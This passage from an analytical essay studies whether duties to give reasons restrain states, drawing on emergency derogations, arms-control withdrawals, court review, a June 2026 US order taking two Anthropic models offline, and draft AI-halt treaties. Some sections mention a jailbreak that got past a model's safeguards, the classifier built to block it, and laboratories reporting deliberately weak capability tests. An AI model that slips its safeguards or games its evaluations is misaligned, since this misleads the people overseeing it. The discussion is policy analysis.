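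The result for trade and aid is hard to reconcile with theories in which other governments punish violations. If states filed notices to protect their reputation abroad, those that depended on American or European money should have behaved differently. Hafner-Burton and colleagues conclude that governments are addressing voters and judges at home. By filing a notice, a government tells them that the restrictions are temporary and lawful, and so gains time. They can also judge its conduct against the notice. If a notice suspends freedom of assembly in one region for twelve months, an opposition party can object when police break up a meeting elsewhere or in the thirteenth month.

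So the same notice protects the government at first and exposes it later. This protection resembles the excuse that Morse and Pratt's respondents accepted. Whether the exposure matters depends on how much the notices contain. On average, 89 per cent of the notices that a government filed in a year identified the suspended rights, and 86 per cent gave an expected duration. The share giving a duration was about 30 percentage points higher in countries with courts that could check the government. The coding recorded only whether a notice contained the information, not how good the information was.

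There is weaker evidence that governments answerable to voters and courts also end their emergencies sooner, as they should if exposure restrains them. In the statistical model of duration, neither democracy nor strong courts consistently predicted when a derogation would end. Democracies ended theirs quickly when violence was low but kept them for years when it was high. In other countries, duration depended little on violence. Turkey, for example, suspended several rights in ten south-eastern provinces in August 1990, lifted the restrictions in several provinces early in 1991, and by May 1992 had withdrawn its derogation from all but one right. We would expect this gradual withdrawal if having to state a reason limited the government, but a government that wanted emergency powers only while it needed them would do the same without giving any reason.

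The pattern may not hold for every emergency. *Pandemic Pass?*, a study of derogations during Covid-19, found that the earlier finding about democracies did not fit the countries that derogated. The duty also does little to limit governments that face no domestic check. Eric Neumayer has examined whether violations rise while a notice is in force. Hafner-Burton and colleagues cite him as finding that autocracies violate most of the covenant's rights more during emergencies.

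### Notices of withdrawal

Many arms control treaties let a party leave if it decides for itself that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. Its notice of withdrawal must state those events. Unlike an Article 51 letter, the notice arrives before the act it justifies takes effect, so other governments have time to respond to the reasons.

North Korea announced on 12 March 1993 that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. One reason it gave was an American and South Korean military exercise, which it called a rehearsal for nuclear war. The other was that the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states keep the treaty, had demanded to inspect two sites. North Korea regarded this demand as biased. Britain, Russia and the United States, the treaty's depositaries, publicly doubted that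 these were the kind of extraordinary events the treaty means. The Security Council asked North Korea to reconsider.

On 11 June, a day before the withdrawal would have taken effect, North Korea suspended it after talks with the United States. Their joint statement included assurances against the threat or use of force and support for impartial inspections, which corresponded closely to North Korea's two complaints. The stated reasons appear to have shaped the agenda for negotiation. But the three months' notice gave the two sides time to talk, and American diplomats hardly needed the stated reasons to learn what North Korea objected to. A treaty that required notice without reasons might have led to the same talks.

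On 10 January 2003 North Korea announced that it was ending the suspension of its 1993 withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and would leave the next day, since it had already served all but one day of its notice. It again blamed American hostility and the inspectors, and said that it did not intend to make nuclear weapons. With the waiting period almost entirely served, the duty to state reasons did not delay its exit. The other parties never agreed on whether the withdrawal was valid, and the Security Council took no measures against North Korea that year. The Council imposed sanctions within days of North Korea's nuclear test in October 2006, but the bad reasons and the broken assurance had brought no comparable penalty.

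The United States used a similar clause to leave the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. President George W. Bush gave Russia the required six months' notice on 13 December 2001. He cited the danger that hostile states and groups would obtain weapons of mass destruction, and said that some were developing long-range missiles. He had argued for moving beyond the treaty in a speech that May, so the events in the notice explained a policy he already favoured. President Vladimir Putin called the decision a mistake but said that it did not threaten Russia's security. The two presidents signed a new treaty on nuclear warheads in May 2002, before the withdrawal took effect.

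Russia could do little about the American reasons because the missiles in question belonged to other countries. In 1993, by contrast, the United States could at least offer North Korea assurances. This suggests that stating a reason leads to negotiation only if the other side can remove its cause. Even that is not enough, as the American withdrawal from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019 showed. The United States named a specific Russian missile and offered to stay if Russia destroyed it. Russia denied that the missile broke the treaty, and the United States left when the six-month notice period expired.

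The Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel landmines, requires a withdrawing state to give "a full explanation of the reasons motivating this withdrawal" to the other parties, the UN Secretary-General and the Security Council. Between June and August 2025, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland became the first states to give notice. All five cited the threat from Russia, which had invaded Ukraine and never joined the convention. Latvia gave its explanation after deciding to leave, since its parliament had voted for withdrawal in April, two months before the government sent its notice.

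The article sets no standard that the reasons have to meet. It does not even require "extraordinary events", so a government can leave for any reason if it explains itself fully. The five had already persuaded their parliaments with the argument they gave the UN, and their main allies shared their view of Russia. Norway also borders Russia but stayed in the convention, so the reason the five gave did not make leaving unavoidable.

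Another sentence in the same article was a more serious obstacle. If a state is at war when the six months end, its withdrawal does not take effect until the war is over. Ukraine, which wanted to use mines against the Russian army, therefore could not leave, however good its explanation. In July 2025 it instead told the UN that it was suspending the convention, which the text does not provide for, and several parties objected. The wartime condition did not stop Ukraine from acting, but it forced Ukraine into an argument it would otherwise not have needed. The duty to explain had no comparable effect on the five states that could leave.

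### When judges can reject the reasons

Judges occasionally review derogation notices. In November 1988 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that British police had held terrorism suspects from Northern Ireland too long before bringing them to a judge. The government kept its power to hold suspects for up to seven days and, a month later, filed a derogation that covered it. The court accepted that derogation in 1993, so its review had led the government to justify the policy but not to end it.

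After the attacks of 11 September 2001 Britain derogated again, so that it could detain foreign terrorism suspects without trial if it could not deport them. In December 2004 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, rejected the derogation by eight judges to one. Most of the judges accepted that there was an emergency, but objected that the measure did not fit the stated reason, because British citizens who posed the same kind of threat remained free. The ruling did not strike down the detention law, but the government let the power lapse in March 2005 and replaced it with control orders, which could restrict the movements of British and foreign suspects alike.

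This is the clearest restraint in any of these records. Judges tested the government's policy against the reason it gave in 2001 and, three years later, found that the policy fell short. The restraint was partial, because control orders were also severe and now applied to citizens too. The notice alone had not freed the detainees, and much of the credit belongs to Britain's own Human Rights Act, which let domestic judges apply the European convention.

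*Djibouti v. France* concerned the file from an ongoing French criminal investigation into the death of Bernard Borrel, a French judge who died in Djibouti in 1995 while working there as an adviser. Djibouti asked for the file in November 2004 under the 1986 convention. A French investigating judge refused because classified intelligence material appeared throughout it, but the letter Djibouti received in June 2005 said only that France could not comply.

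The ICJ reviewed France's refusal for good faith in 2008 and found that the investigating judge's reasons fell within the self-judging clause. But another article of the convention requires a state to give reasons for any refusal, and the court found unanimously that France had broken that duty. Citing the clause alone would not have been enough, because France owed at least a short explanation. The court said that an explanation allows the refusing state to show its good faith and may help the other state change its request to avoid the objection. A duty to give reasons can therefore bind a state even when the decision is its own to make.

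The breach had almost no consequences for France. The court treated its own finding as sufficient redress and did not order France to hand over the file. It did not need to order France to publish its reasons, since they had already become public. Any practical effect is on later cases, because a government lawyer who refuses a request under such a clause now knows to add a paragraph giving reasons. That paragraph might be a rationalisation, but writing it requires somebody to check that a reason exists.

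The WTO case involved a much more serious quarrel. From 2014 Russia restricted Ukrainian goods crossing its territory to Kazakhstan and other countries. Ukraine sued, and Russia answered that the security exception in Article XXI left the matter entirely to Russia, so that the panel had no power to decide it. In *Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019), the first panel ruling on the exception, the panel disagreed and divided the decision between itself and the state:

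- The panel decides whether there is a war or "other emergency in international relations".
- The state defines its own essential security interests, but in good faith, and it must describe them well enough to show that they are genuine.
- The measures must have a plausible connection with those interests.

The further an emergency is from armed conflict, the less obvious the state's interests are and the more it has to explain them. Russia said very little, identifying the emergency mainly by its date and by well-known facts, and avoided describing its conflict with Ukraine directly. The panel called this "minimally satisfactory" because the UN General Assembly had already recognised that the situation involved armed conflict. Russia won and could keep its restrictions.

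The test mattered more for the next governments that relied on the exception. In 2020 a panel accepted part of Saudi Arabia's defence of measures against Qatar. It rejected the claim that security justified the failure to prosecute a company that pirated Qatari sports broadcasts, because it could see no connection between that failure and security. In December 2022 other panels ruled against the American steel and aluminium tariffs of 2018. Washington had defended the tariffs on security grounds, but the panels found no emergency in international relations.

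The United States rejected those rulings and said it would keep the tariffs. It appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had had too few members to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States had blocked new appointments. The appeal therefore prevented the rulings from taking effect. In 2025 the United States raised its steel tariffs to 50 per cent, even though the panels had examined its reasons closely and publicly found them inadequate.

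### What review adds when the stakes are low

States choose whether to accept a court's jurisdiction, and they accept it more readily when less is at stake. France accepted the ICJ's jurisdiction in the Djibouti case only after Djibouti had filed it, and only for that dispute. The United States withdrew its general acceptance of the ICJ's jurisdiction after being sued over a covert war. Treaties with judicial review therefore tend to cover less important matters than treaties without it, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of review by comparing them.

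Comparing duties to give reasons with and without judicial review can be misleading. Suppose that such a duty stops 30 of every 100 doubtful acts when little is at stake and 5 of every 100 when a great deal is, whether or not judges can review them. If states accept review only for the small matters, a researcher will find that the duty stops 30 per cent of doubtful acts with review and 5 per cent without it, even though the whole difference comes from the stakes.

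The British derogations are more useful because they concern the same government, the same convention and the same kind of power. The government kept its earlier policy after judges accepted its reasons, but changed its later policy after judges rejected them in 2004. These are only two cases, and the 2004 judges faced a harsher measure than the earlier judges. But the stakes were high in both, so low stakes cannot explain why review had an effect.

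Judges also demand less justification as the stakes rise. The WTO test requires less explanation the closer a situation is to war, and human rights courts usually accept a government's word that an emergency exists. So even if states submitted their largest decisions to courts, judges would probably review them lightly. This weakens any inference from how these duties work in trade or criminal cooperation to how they would work in security.

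The threshold model shows why exposure alone achieved so little over steel. Suppose a panel is certain to detect a bad justification, so that *p* is 1, but the state loses only 5 when it does. The expected loss is 5, so a government would have less to fear from the panel than from the critics in the earlier example, where the expected loss was 18 with no judge involved. In Britain after 2004 the loss was larger, because ministers would have had to keep locking people up after the highest court had condemned the policy.

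The comparison suggests that judicial review restrains states to a limited extent. Judges made governments give reasons they would otherwise have withheld, and checked whether those reasons fitted the measures. This changed what governments did when domestic institutions gave the ruling weight, but seldom otherwise. The withdrawals suggest that a waiting period and a negotiating partner who can act on a state's reasons can also restrain it, without a judge. North Korea reconsidered withdrawing under these conditions in 1993, but left in 2003 when neither was present.

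## The United States order that took two AI models offline in June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the United States government cut off foreign access to two of the most capable AI models then available, based on its own finding that they posed a security risk. The order took effect without a waiting period and before any judge had examined the finding. It is the closest real case to a halt determination, but it was not one, because it was a domestic measure about who could use finished models.

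Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 three days earlier. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both run on the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The public could use Fable 5, which had safeguards that block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only selected partners who defend computer systems could use it.

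At 5.21 on a Friday afternoon Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. From then on it needed a licence to give access to either model to any foreign national anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it switched both models off for every customer.

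### The reasons the government gave

Early accounts of the letter seem to conflict. Anthropic wrote that it "did not provide specific details" of the government's concern (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). Bloomberg's reporters saw a copy and found no basis for the restrictions beyond the laws Lutnick cited (*Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, The Straits Times). Reuters also saw a copy, but reported that Lutnick had warned of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, iTnews).

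These accounts are consistent if Lutnick stated a conclusion without giving the facts behind it. The regulation he invoked uses the phrase "unacceptable risk", so he was declaring that its condition had been met. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that he did not explain which military intelligence uses the models made possible.

The facts came out through other channels, and they varied with the person giving them.

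| When | Who gave the reason | The reason |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Lutnick, in the letter | Risk of use by, or diversion to, foreign military intelligence |
| 12 June | Officials, orally, by Anthropic's account | A possible way round Fable 5's safeguards |
| By 15 June | David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser | A serious bypass that Anthropic had refused to fix |
| By 15 June | A single source in press reports | A China-linked group had gained access to Mythos |

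Sacks gave the fullest version of the government's case, which Rozenshtein (2026) summarises in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. According to Sacks, a partner trusted by both sides, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a *jailbreak*, a way of prompting a model past its safeguards. The administration asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and imposed the order when the company refused. Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon".

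Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and the flaws found with it minor and already known, and said officials had given it only verbal evidence. On 30 June it added a detail missing from its first statement, that in one case Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. It said every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. As for the report about a China-linked group, Anthropic said officials had never raised the matter with it (Hoefer, 2026, *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*).

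### A power that requires a finding but no explanation

Lutnick relied on a regulation and a statute. The regulation, as published by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, allows the bureau to tell a company that it needs a licence because of an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries. The regulation does not require the bureau to state any facts. A company can apply for a licence, but the bureau starts from a presumption of refusal.

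The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department impose interim controls on important new technologies by informing a company that it needs a licence. The US Code also exempts most export control decisions from the general law on how agencies must make decisions and how courts review them. The power therefore works much like a self-judging clause, although its wording does not leave the finding to the department's opinion.

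Congress did require explanations elsewhere in the same law. The president must tell two congressional committees in advance about any proposed change to the export regulations and explain its purpose. The department must also allow public comment when it identifies technologies to control, according to the statute's text on govinfo, the government's archive of official documents. The duty to notify Congress does not apply to a letter to a single company, because such a letter changes no regulation. On 18 June four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether his department had complied with the public comment requirement. In their letter, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they also asked for the technical evaluations and the criteria for lifting the order.

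It is also doubtful that the power covered this order. Someone who uses a model over the internet receives its answers but never the model itself. In Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, Mayer Brown lawyers cite three opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the bureau advised that remote access to software is not an export. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

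The order also did not fit the legal ground given for it. The regulation concerns the military intelligence services of a short list of countries, but the order covered every foreign national in the world. When Britain's highest court rejected the detention of foreign terrorism suspects in 2004, most of the judges objected to the same kind of mismatch.

### What had changed by 30 June

On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 was back online the next day.

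Anthropic had changed the safeguards by training a new *classifier*, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It reports that in over 99 per cent of cases the classifier blocks the technique Amazon found. The classifier also blocks more of programmers' harmless requests. The Commerce Department's own testing centre examined the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If the centre thought this of the old ones too, it is harder to see why the department needed to act so drastically.

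People's interpretation of the evidence had changed more than the evidence itself. Amazon's report was the same, but Anthropic, Amazon and the government had now reviewed it together. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had publicly supported Anthropic's position two days after the order. Anthropic's tests of other models also support its position, though the company had an interest in that result.

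According to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Lutnick wrote that he had lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for present and future models, and report malicious activity. He did not base the decision on a finding that the risk had gone, and he reserved the right to reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

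Two lawyers at Spencer Fane criticise these terms in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) because the details of the commitments remain secret and Lutnick set no criteria for reimposing the controls. He also addressed the letter to another Anthropic executive instead of the chief executive, Dario Amodei, whom the administration had attacked. The lawyers think this shows the two sides negotiating around a political quarrel. They are not neutral, because their firm had represented Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer that sued to overturn the order. Still, the terms they describe look more like a bargain than a revised finding.

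### Was the security ground a pretext?

The dispute began months earlier, when Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In late February Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, banned government employees from using Anthropic's technology and labelled the company a "supply chain risk" to national security, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*. The label effectively barred agencies and government contractors from doing business with the company.

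A court granted a preliminary injunction that stopped these sanctions from taking effect, according to *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory* by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that had urged the court to grant it. The injunction was provisional, and Anthropic was still fighting the blacklisting in court when the June order arrived. The ruling concerned a different measure by a different department, so it cannot settle whether security was the real reason for the June order.

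Several facts make the June order look like a continuation of the same dispute. After the order, Hegseth wrote that every passing day proved the Pentagon right to have thrown Anthropic out. The government reportedly had no plans to place similar controls on other models with comparable abilities. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had worked with the company to test Fable 5 before the launch and had approved its release.

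But Amazon's report was real, and as a major investor in Anthropic, Amazon had something to lose by alarming the government about the company. The approval is also consistent with officials honestly changing their minds after new information. If the government had mainly wanted to punish Anthropic, it could have kept the controls in place after 18 days. It also asked Anthropic's rival OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first, so its worry was not confined to one firm. However, this was a request, whereas the order to Anthropic was backed by criminal penalties.

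The evidence does not establish that the security concern was a pretext, and officials may well have had both motives. Their silence made the suspicion harder to dispel. In the earlier Bayesian example, honest governments that could not publish their reasons appeared to be probably lying. If the security concern was genuine, the Commerce Department put itself in that position by choice, since it could at least have said whether it had tested rival models in the same way.

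No court examined the department's reasons either. Legion filed its suit on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded the government's powers, and dropped it once access returned (Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*). The claim that using a model counts as exporting it therefore remains untested in court. Hoefer warns that such actions can add up to a rule before anyone sets out to write one.

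### What a duty to publish reasons would have altered

Those who think that justification restrains states can cite the June order as an example of how a government behaves when it does not have to explain itself. The government made the decision in about a day, and the order was so broad that it shut Anthropic's foreign researchers out of the models. Rozenshtein notes that such a control could bar some of the people needed to fix the fault. An official who had to write down how a Canadian engineer in San Francisco might pass a model to Chinese military intelligence would probably have noticed the problem before the letter went out, rather than two weeks later.

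Sceptics can answer that the department would simply have added a paragraph about Amazon's report, which officials already had. They can also point to President Trump's executive order of 2 June, which disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. Ten days later, his administration imposed a licence requirement on two of them. Critics quoted the disclaimer against the administration, as the theory of hypocrisy costs predicts, but the prospect of such criticism had not deterred it. A government lawyer could reply that export controls are separate from the new framework.

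The leak of Lutnick's letter is a rough test of publicity's effect. Once Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, anyone could compare its stated reason with its scope. The order stayed in force unchanged for another ten days before it was eased. Anthropic's technical staff had been meeting officials almost every day, however, and those talks alone could explain the easing. The same difficulty arose with North Korea's withdrawal notice in 1993.

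Some European lawmakers called the American power over access a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to build its own AI. This reaction is a real penalty for the United States, but it is a response to the power itself, because a well-argued letter would have left Europe just as dependent on Washington.

On this evidence, a duty to publish reasons would probably not have prevented the order. It might have narrowed the order, because the stated risk concerned a few countries' military services. It could also have shortened it. If Lutnick had given the bypass as his reason, the order would have had a clear end point, once Anthropic had blocked the bypass and the government's testers had confirmed it. Instead, nobody outside the talks knew what would satisfy him. He could have stated that condition without revealing the bypass technique, which might have helped attackers.

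*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026), by a former AI executive, proposes a 72-hour emergency review, then a temporary order, with a written determination due within 30 days. The June order lasted 18 days, so under this scheme the government could have withdrawn it before the written determination was due. Most of the restraint would therefore have come from the review before the order.

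Anthropic was also unusually well placed to criticise the order. It had the model, had seen a report it believed to be the basis of the order, and could run the same test on its competitors' systems within days. Under a treaty, other governments reading a state's reasons would seldom have any of these advantages. The American government needed nobody's agreement, because it could threaten the company with prosecution. It also did not order Anthropic to stop training anything, so the case cannot show how a government would explain halting its own country's AI development while its rivals watched.

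## How both views apply to a state that declares an AI halt condition met

No agreement to halt AI development is in force, so no government has yet had to decide whether a halt condition has been met. The closest process is a set of talks between the United States and China, whose companies train most of the leading models.

In September 2026, shortly before Xi Jinping visited the White House, American officials proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. After the summit, the White House announced a channel for such incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after President Trump's preferred term for AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would have to tell the other. The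 summit produced no formal AI agreement, according to Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*. An article in War on the Rocks (2026), a defence website, treats the plans as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other. The plans set no limits on AI development and include no verification or enforcement.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. VOA (2026), the American government's international broadcaster, reported that the incident channel was still not operating days before the meeting. Officials hoped to use the talks to agree on ways of warning each other about safety problems and sharing methods for testing advanced systems. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which gives the Chinese account, reports that Xi called for closer coordination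 against AI safety risks and for AI to stay under human control. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that the two sides announced no major breakthrough.

Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, told a television interviewer on 20 November that the United States and China had agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA notes that no written statement released after the talks contains this agreement. The agreement concerns how armed forces use AI and would not stop anyone from training a more capable model. Trump said that both leaders want regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, but he has also declared that the United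 States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

A government that wanted to declare a halt condition met would have no clause to cite. For now, only unofficial drafts show what such a clause might require.

### What the drafts would make a state explain

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that regards superhuman AI as a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Smaller runs above 10²² would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site.

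Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a finished system can do, but they note that nobody can confidently predict this before training. Computing power is easier to measure, so they limit that instead. The nearest thing in their draft to a capability trigger is the power of the coalition's technical body to pause training if monitoring shows "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors". The decision would not be unilateral, although the United States and China could each veto it. The draft does not define "worrisome" or require the body to publish its reasons.

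Under what the draft calls Protective Actions, a state may act on its own determination where there is "credible evidence" that anyone, inside or outside the coalition, is breaking the limits to develop superintelligence or is about to. The permitted measures range from sabotaging computers to destroying AI hardware by military force. The draft presumes that any unauthorised development beyond the training limits aims at superintelligence, so a state with evidence of an illegal training run would not have to prove its purpose.

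The acting state must publish a statement when its action begins, or as soon as security permits. The statement must explain the protective purpose, identify the activities and assets targeted, state the conditions for stopping, and promise to stop once they hold. Article 51 of the UN Charter requires none of this. The American letter on Iran in March 2026 would not have met these requirements, because it named no event that would end the war.

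But the state would not have to show its evidence. It could name a data centre and promise to stop once the facility no longer worked, without saying how it knew what the facility was doing. Other governments could dispute the evidence, because the draft, unlike a self-judging clause, does not leave it to the state's own opinion, but they would have difficulty finding anyone with the power to reject it. An Executive Council reviews each action, but its decisions require consensus, and at first its only members are the United States and China. If the consensus rule covers findings against members, each could block a finding against its own strikes, and review would be weakest for the two states most able to act.

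Scher and colleagues concede that no agreement can stop a party from doing what it thinks its security requires. They try to make waiting easier. If one party accuses another of a breach, the accused state has to acknowledge the accusation within 36 hours and clarify the matter within five days. So the accused state also has to explain itself, possibly before anyone acts.

The draft asks for much less from a state that wants to leave. It uses the familiar extraordinary-events clause, with 12 months' notice, but does not require the state to say what the events are. Scher and colleagues rely on physical safeguards instead. The departing state must surrender or disable its large clusters of AI chips, and it remains exposed to Protective Actions afterwards. Given those conditions, requiring reasons would add little restraint, though it would tell the other parties what they could offer to keep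 the state in.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, relies on almost the opposite mechanism. He assumes that the parties cannot switch off each other's AI infrastructure and that material penalties would be minor, so the main reason to comply is the damage a violation would do to a party's reputation. A party could leave the agreement on four months' notice after disclosing the extraordinary events behind its decision.

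This relies heavily on reputation in a field where Guzman expected it to be weak. Finke adds that reputation is especially valuable if states with and without advanced AI continue to gain from trade with each other, which he considers uncertain. If they do not, the two sides of the threshold model move in opposite directions, because a government that expects AI to make it rich and secure without partners has the most to gain by breaking the halt and the least to lose from a bad reputation.

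Finke chose four months because the fastest frontier data centre so far took about that long to build. In his scenario, a state outside the agreement obtains enough chips to match the leading signatories, who need time to stay ahead of it. Other governments could also use those months to respond to the stated reason, for example by pressing the outsider to join. North Korea's 1993 notice suggests that stated reasons are most useful when other states can remove the cause. Finke still rates the extraordinary-events clause low on how well it would track the real danger and on whether anyone could verify that its condition had been met.

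His proposed agreement would also end after five years unless the parties agreed on conditions for relaxing it or extended it by two years. A government that wanted the halt to end could refuse both and let the agreement expire. It would never have to declare that AI had become safe, so a duty to justify such a declaration would not apply.

### Three determinations, three temptations

If a future agreement obliges its parties to publish legal reasons for their halt determinations, the two views predict different conduct for each kind of determination.

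| Determination | The government's temptation | If the duty restrains | If the duty only produces rationalisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival's model has reached the trigger | Accuse too readily, to slow the rival or escape the limit | It repeats the test or asks the rival for an explanation first, and drops doubtful accusations | Accusations follow its own plans, such as a wish to resume training, whatever the test results |
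| Its own model has not reached the trigger | Test weakly or report selectively | It tests harder because it will have to describe the test, and sometimes stops earlier | It trains as planned and reports whichever result falls below the trigger |
| A halt may end | End it when the costs mount or a competitor gains | It waits for the condition it announced at the start | It ends the halt when convenient and announces a condition that the facts already meet |

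The credibility of an accusation against a rival depends on who has to stop. If only the rival must halt, the accuser gives up little, and an insincere government would accuse as readily as a sincere one. If every party must halt, the accuser also gives up its own training, so fewer insincere states would make the claim and observers should learn more from it, as in the Bayesian example. A leading state could still welcome a general halt that preserved its lead. Finke cites an estimate that Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average.

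The worst design would release a state from the limit when it accused a rival of breaking it. Any government that wanted to train a larger model would then have an approved reason to do so. Hurd's account of self-defence would fit such a clause well, since governments would routinely use a rule meant to stop an arms race as their excuse for resuming it.

When a government decides that its own model has not reached the trigger, training continues and no other state knows that it made a decision. The duty to justify must therefore apply at fixed times, such as the end of each large training run. Otherwise the government can comply by never raising the subject. A duty could do more here than for any other determination to raise the chance that somebody notices a bad justification. Once the government has published a claim, a whistleblower only has to show that it is false, rather than explain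 what the government should have disclosed. Scher and colleagues would protect whistleblowers from retaliation and offer them asylum.

Sceptics can answer that a laboratory can easily get a low score honestly, by giving the model poor tools, few attempts or little time and then reporting exactly what it did. Suppose that governments publish 40 scores over several years, with 12 between 45 and 50 per cent, just under a trigger of 50, and only one between 50 and 55. That cluster would suggest manipulation, but it would also appear if governments showed restraint by stopping training when their models approached the trigger. Only outside testing could distinguish the two, because scores from weak testing should rise when somebody else runs the test properly, while the others should stay about the same.

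A government that admits its own model has reached the trigger needs fewer reasons, since it has little to gain by inventing that.

Other parties are least likely to object to a determination that ends a halt, because several of them may want to resume training at once. Finke also expects companies with money at stake to work towards satisfying the ending condition whether or not this reduces the danger. He illustrates the risk with a condition based on attempts to make a model produce harmful output. Testers spent about 3,000 hours on one system, and none of them got harmful answers to all ten test questions. When its developers opened a similar challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days.

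A government that had cited the first result would have given a truthful reason that failed within a week. If public reasons restrain it, it should halt again, because its reason no longer holds. A sceptic would expect it to continue training and offer a new argument that the old test was too strict. The conditions that Scher and colleagues suggest for lifting their ban, such as years of successful research on keeping AI aligned with human aims, leave even more room for such arguments because, like the threat to civilians in Libya, they depend on a judgement about the future.

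### How AI evidence differs from evidence of an attack

In the border case, journalists can photograph the craters that rockets leave, whereas a laboratory that runs an AI test can keep the resulting file to itself. War on the Rocks lists the difficulty of detecting cheating and states' unwillingness to disclose their capabilities among the obstacles to AI arms control, and both would also weaken a duty to give reasons.

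Publishing the file can also do harm. A test of whether a model can help somebody make a pathogen or break into a power station contains descriptions of dangerous work. Even a harmless test loses its value if its questions become public, because developers can train their models on the answers. If a state learned a rival's score from a spy, publishing the score would expose the spy. The technique behind the American order of June 2026 was also risky to publish. Secrecy will therefore often be justified, so a government without evidence can plausibly use it as an excuse.

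Few people could judge the evidence. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 researchers, and think that a much smaller group, probably in the hundreds, is critical to building the most advanced systems. Most of these people work for companies that a halt would hurt, in states that would be making or answering the accusations. Johnstone's interpretive community of officials and lawyers would have to rely on them. In Morse and Pratt's experiment, a false denial lost its effect when a UN body contradicted it. If no such body has access to the model, a false denial may remain effective.

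Governments dispute what counts as an armed attack, and a capability threshold can also be less settled than it looks. A model's score on a capability test depends on the tools, time and number of attempts it gets, so two careful laboratories can report different scores for the same system. The danger associated with a fixed computation limit can also change. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After two years at that rate, a run of 10²⁴ operations would produce a level of ability that takes nine times as many today. A state could then argue in good faith that the agreed limit no longer marks the danger, and a state that only wanted a way out could use the same argument. Finke thinks capability limits are possible in principle, but nobody has yet specified levels of ability precisely enough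 to withstand deliberate evasion.

A duty to explain suits AI better than war in two ways, though. Training a large model takes weeks or months, so a government can usually publish its reasons before it acts, while a state under rocket fire often cannot. A numerical claim about a model is also easier to test than most claims in an Article 51 letter, because a laboratory with access to the model can repeat the measurement.

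### Reasons given in secret

A state that cannot publish its evidence could still show it to a few people. In her 2020 article *Secret Reason-Giving*, the American law professor Ashley Deeks argues that having to give reasons can discipline national security officials even when the public never sees what they write.

Secrecy weakens some mechanisms of restraint more than others. Voters cannot punish a leader over a document they have not seen, and critics cannot quote it. But officials still have to set out their case on paper, as Goldsmith did for Blair before the invasion of Iraq. The people who read it can change their opinion of the state and refuse to help if they find the case weak. If officials think harder when they cannot predict their readers' views, as Tetlock's experiments suggest, a panel of technical experts drawn by lot would be a better audience than a group of friendly intelligence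 services.

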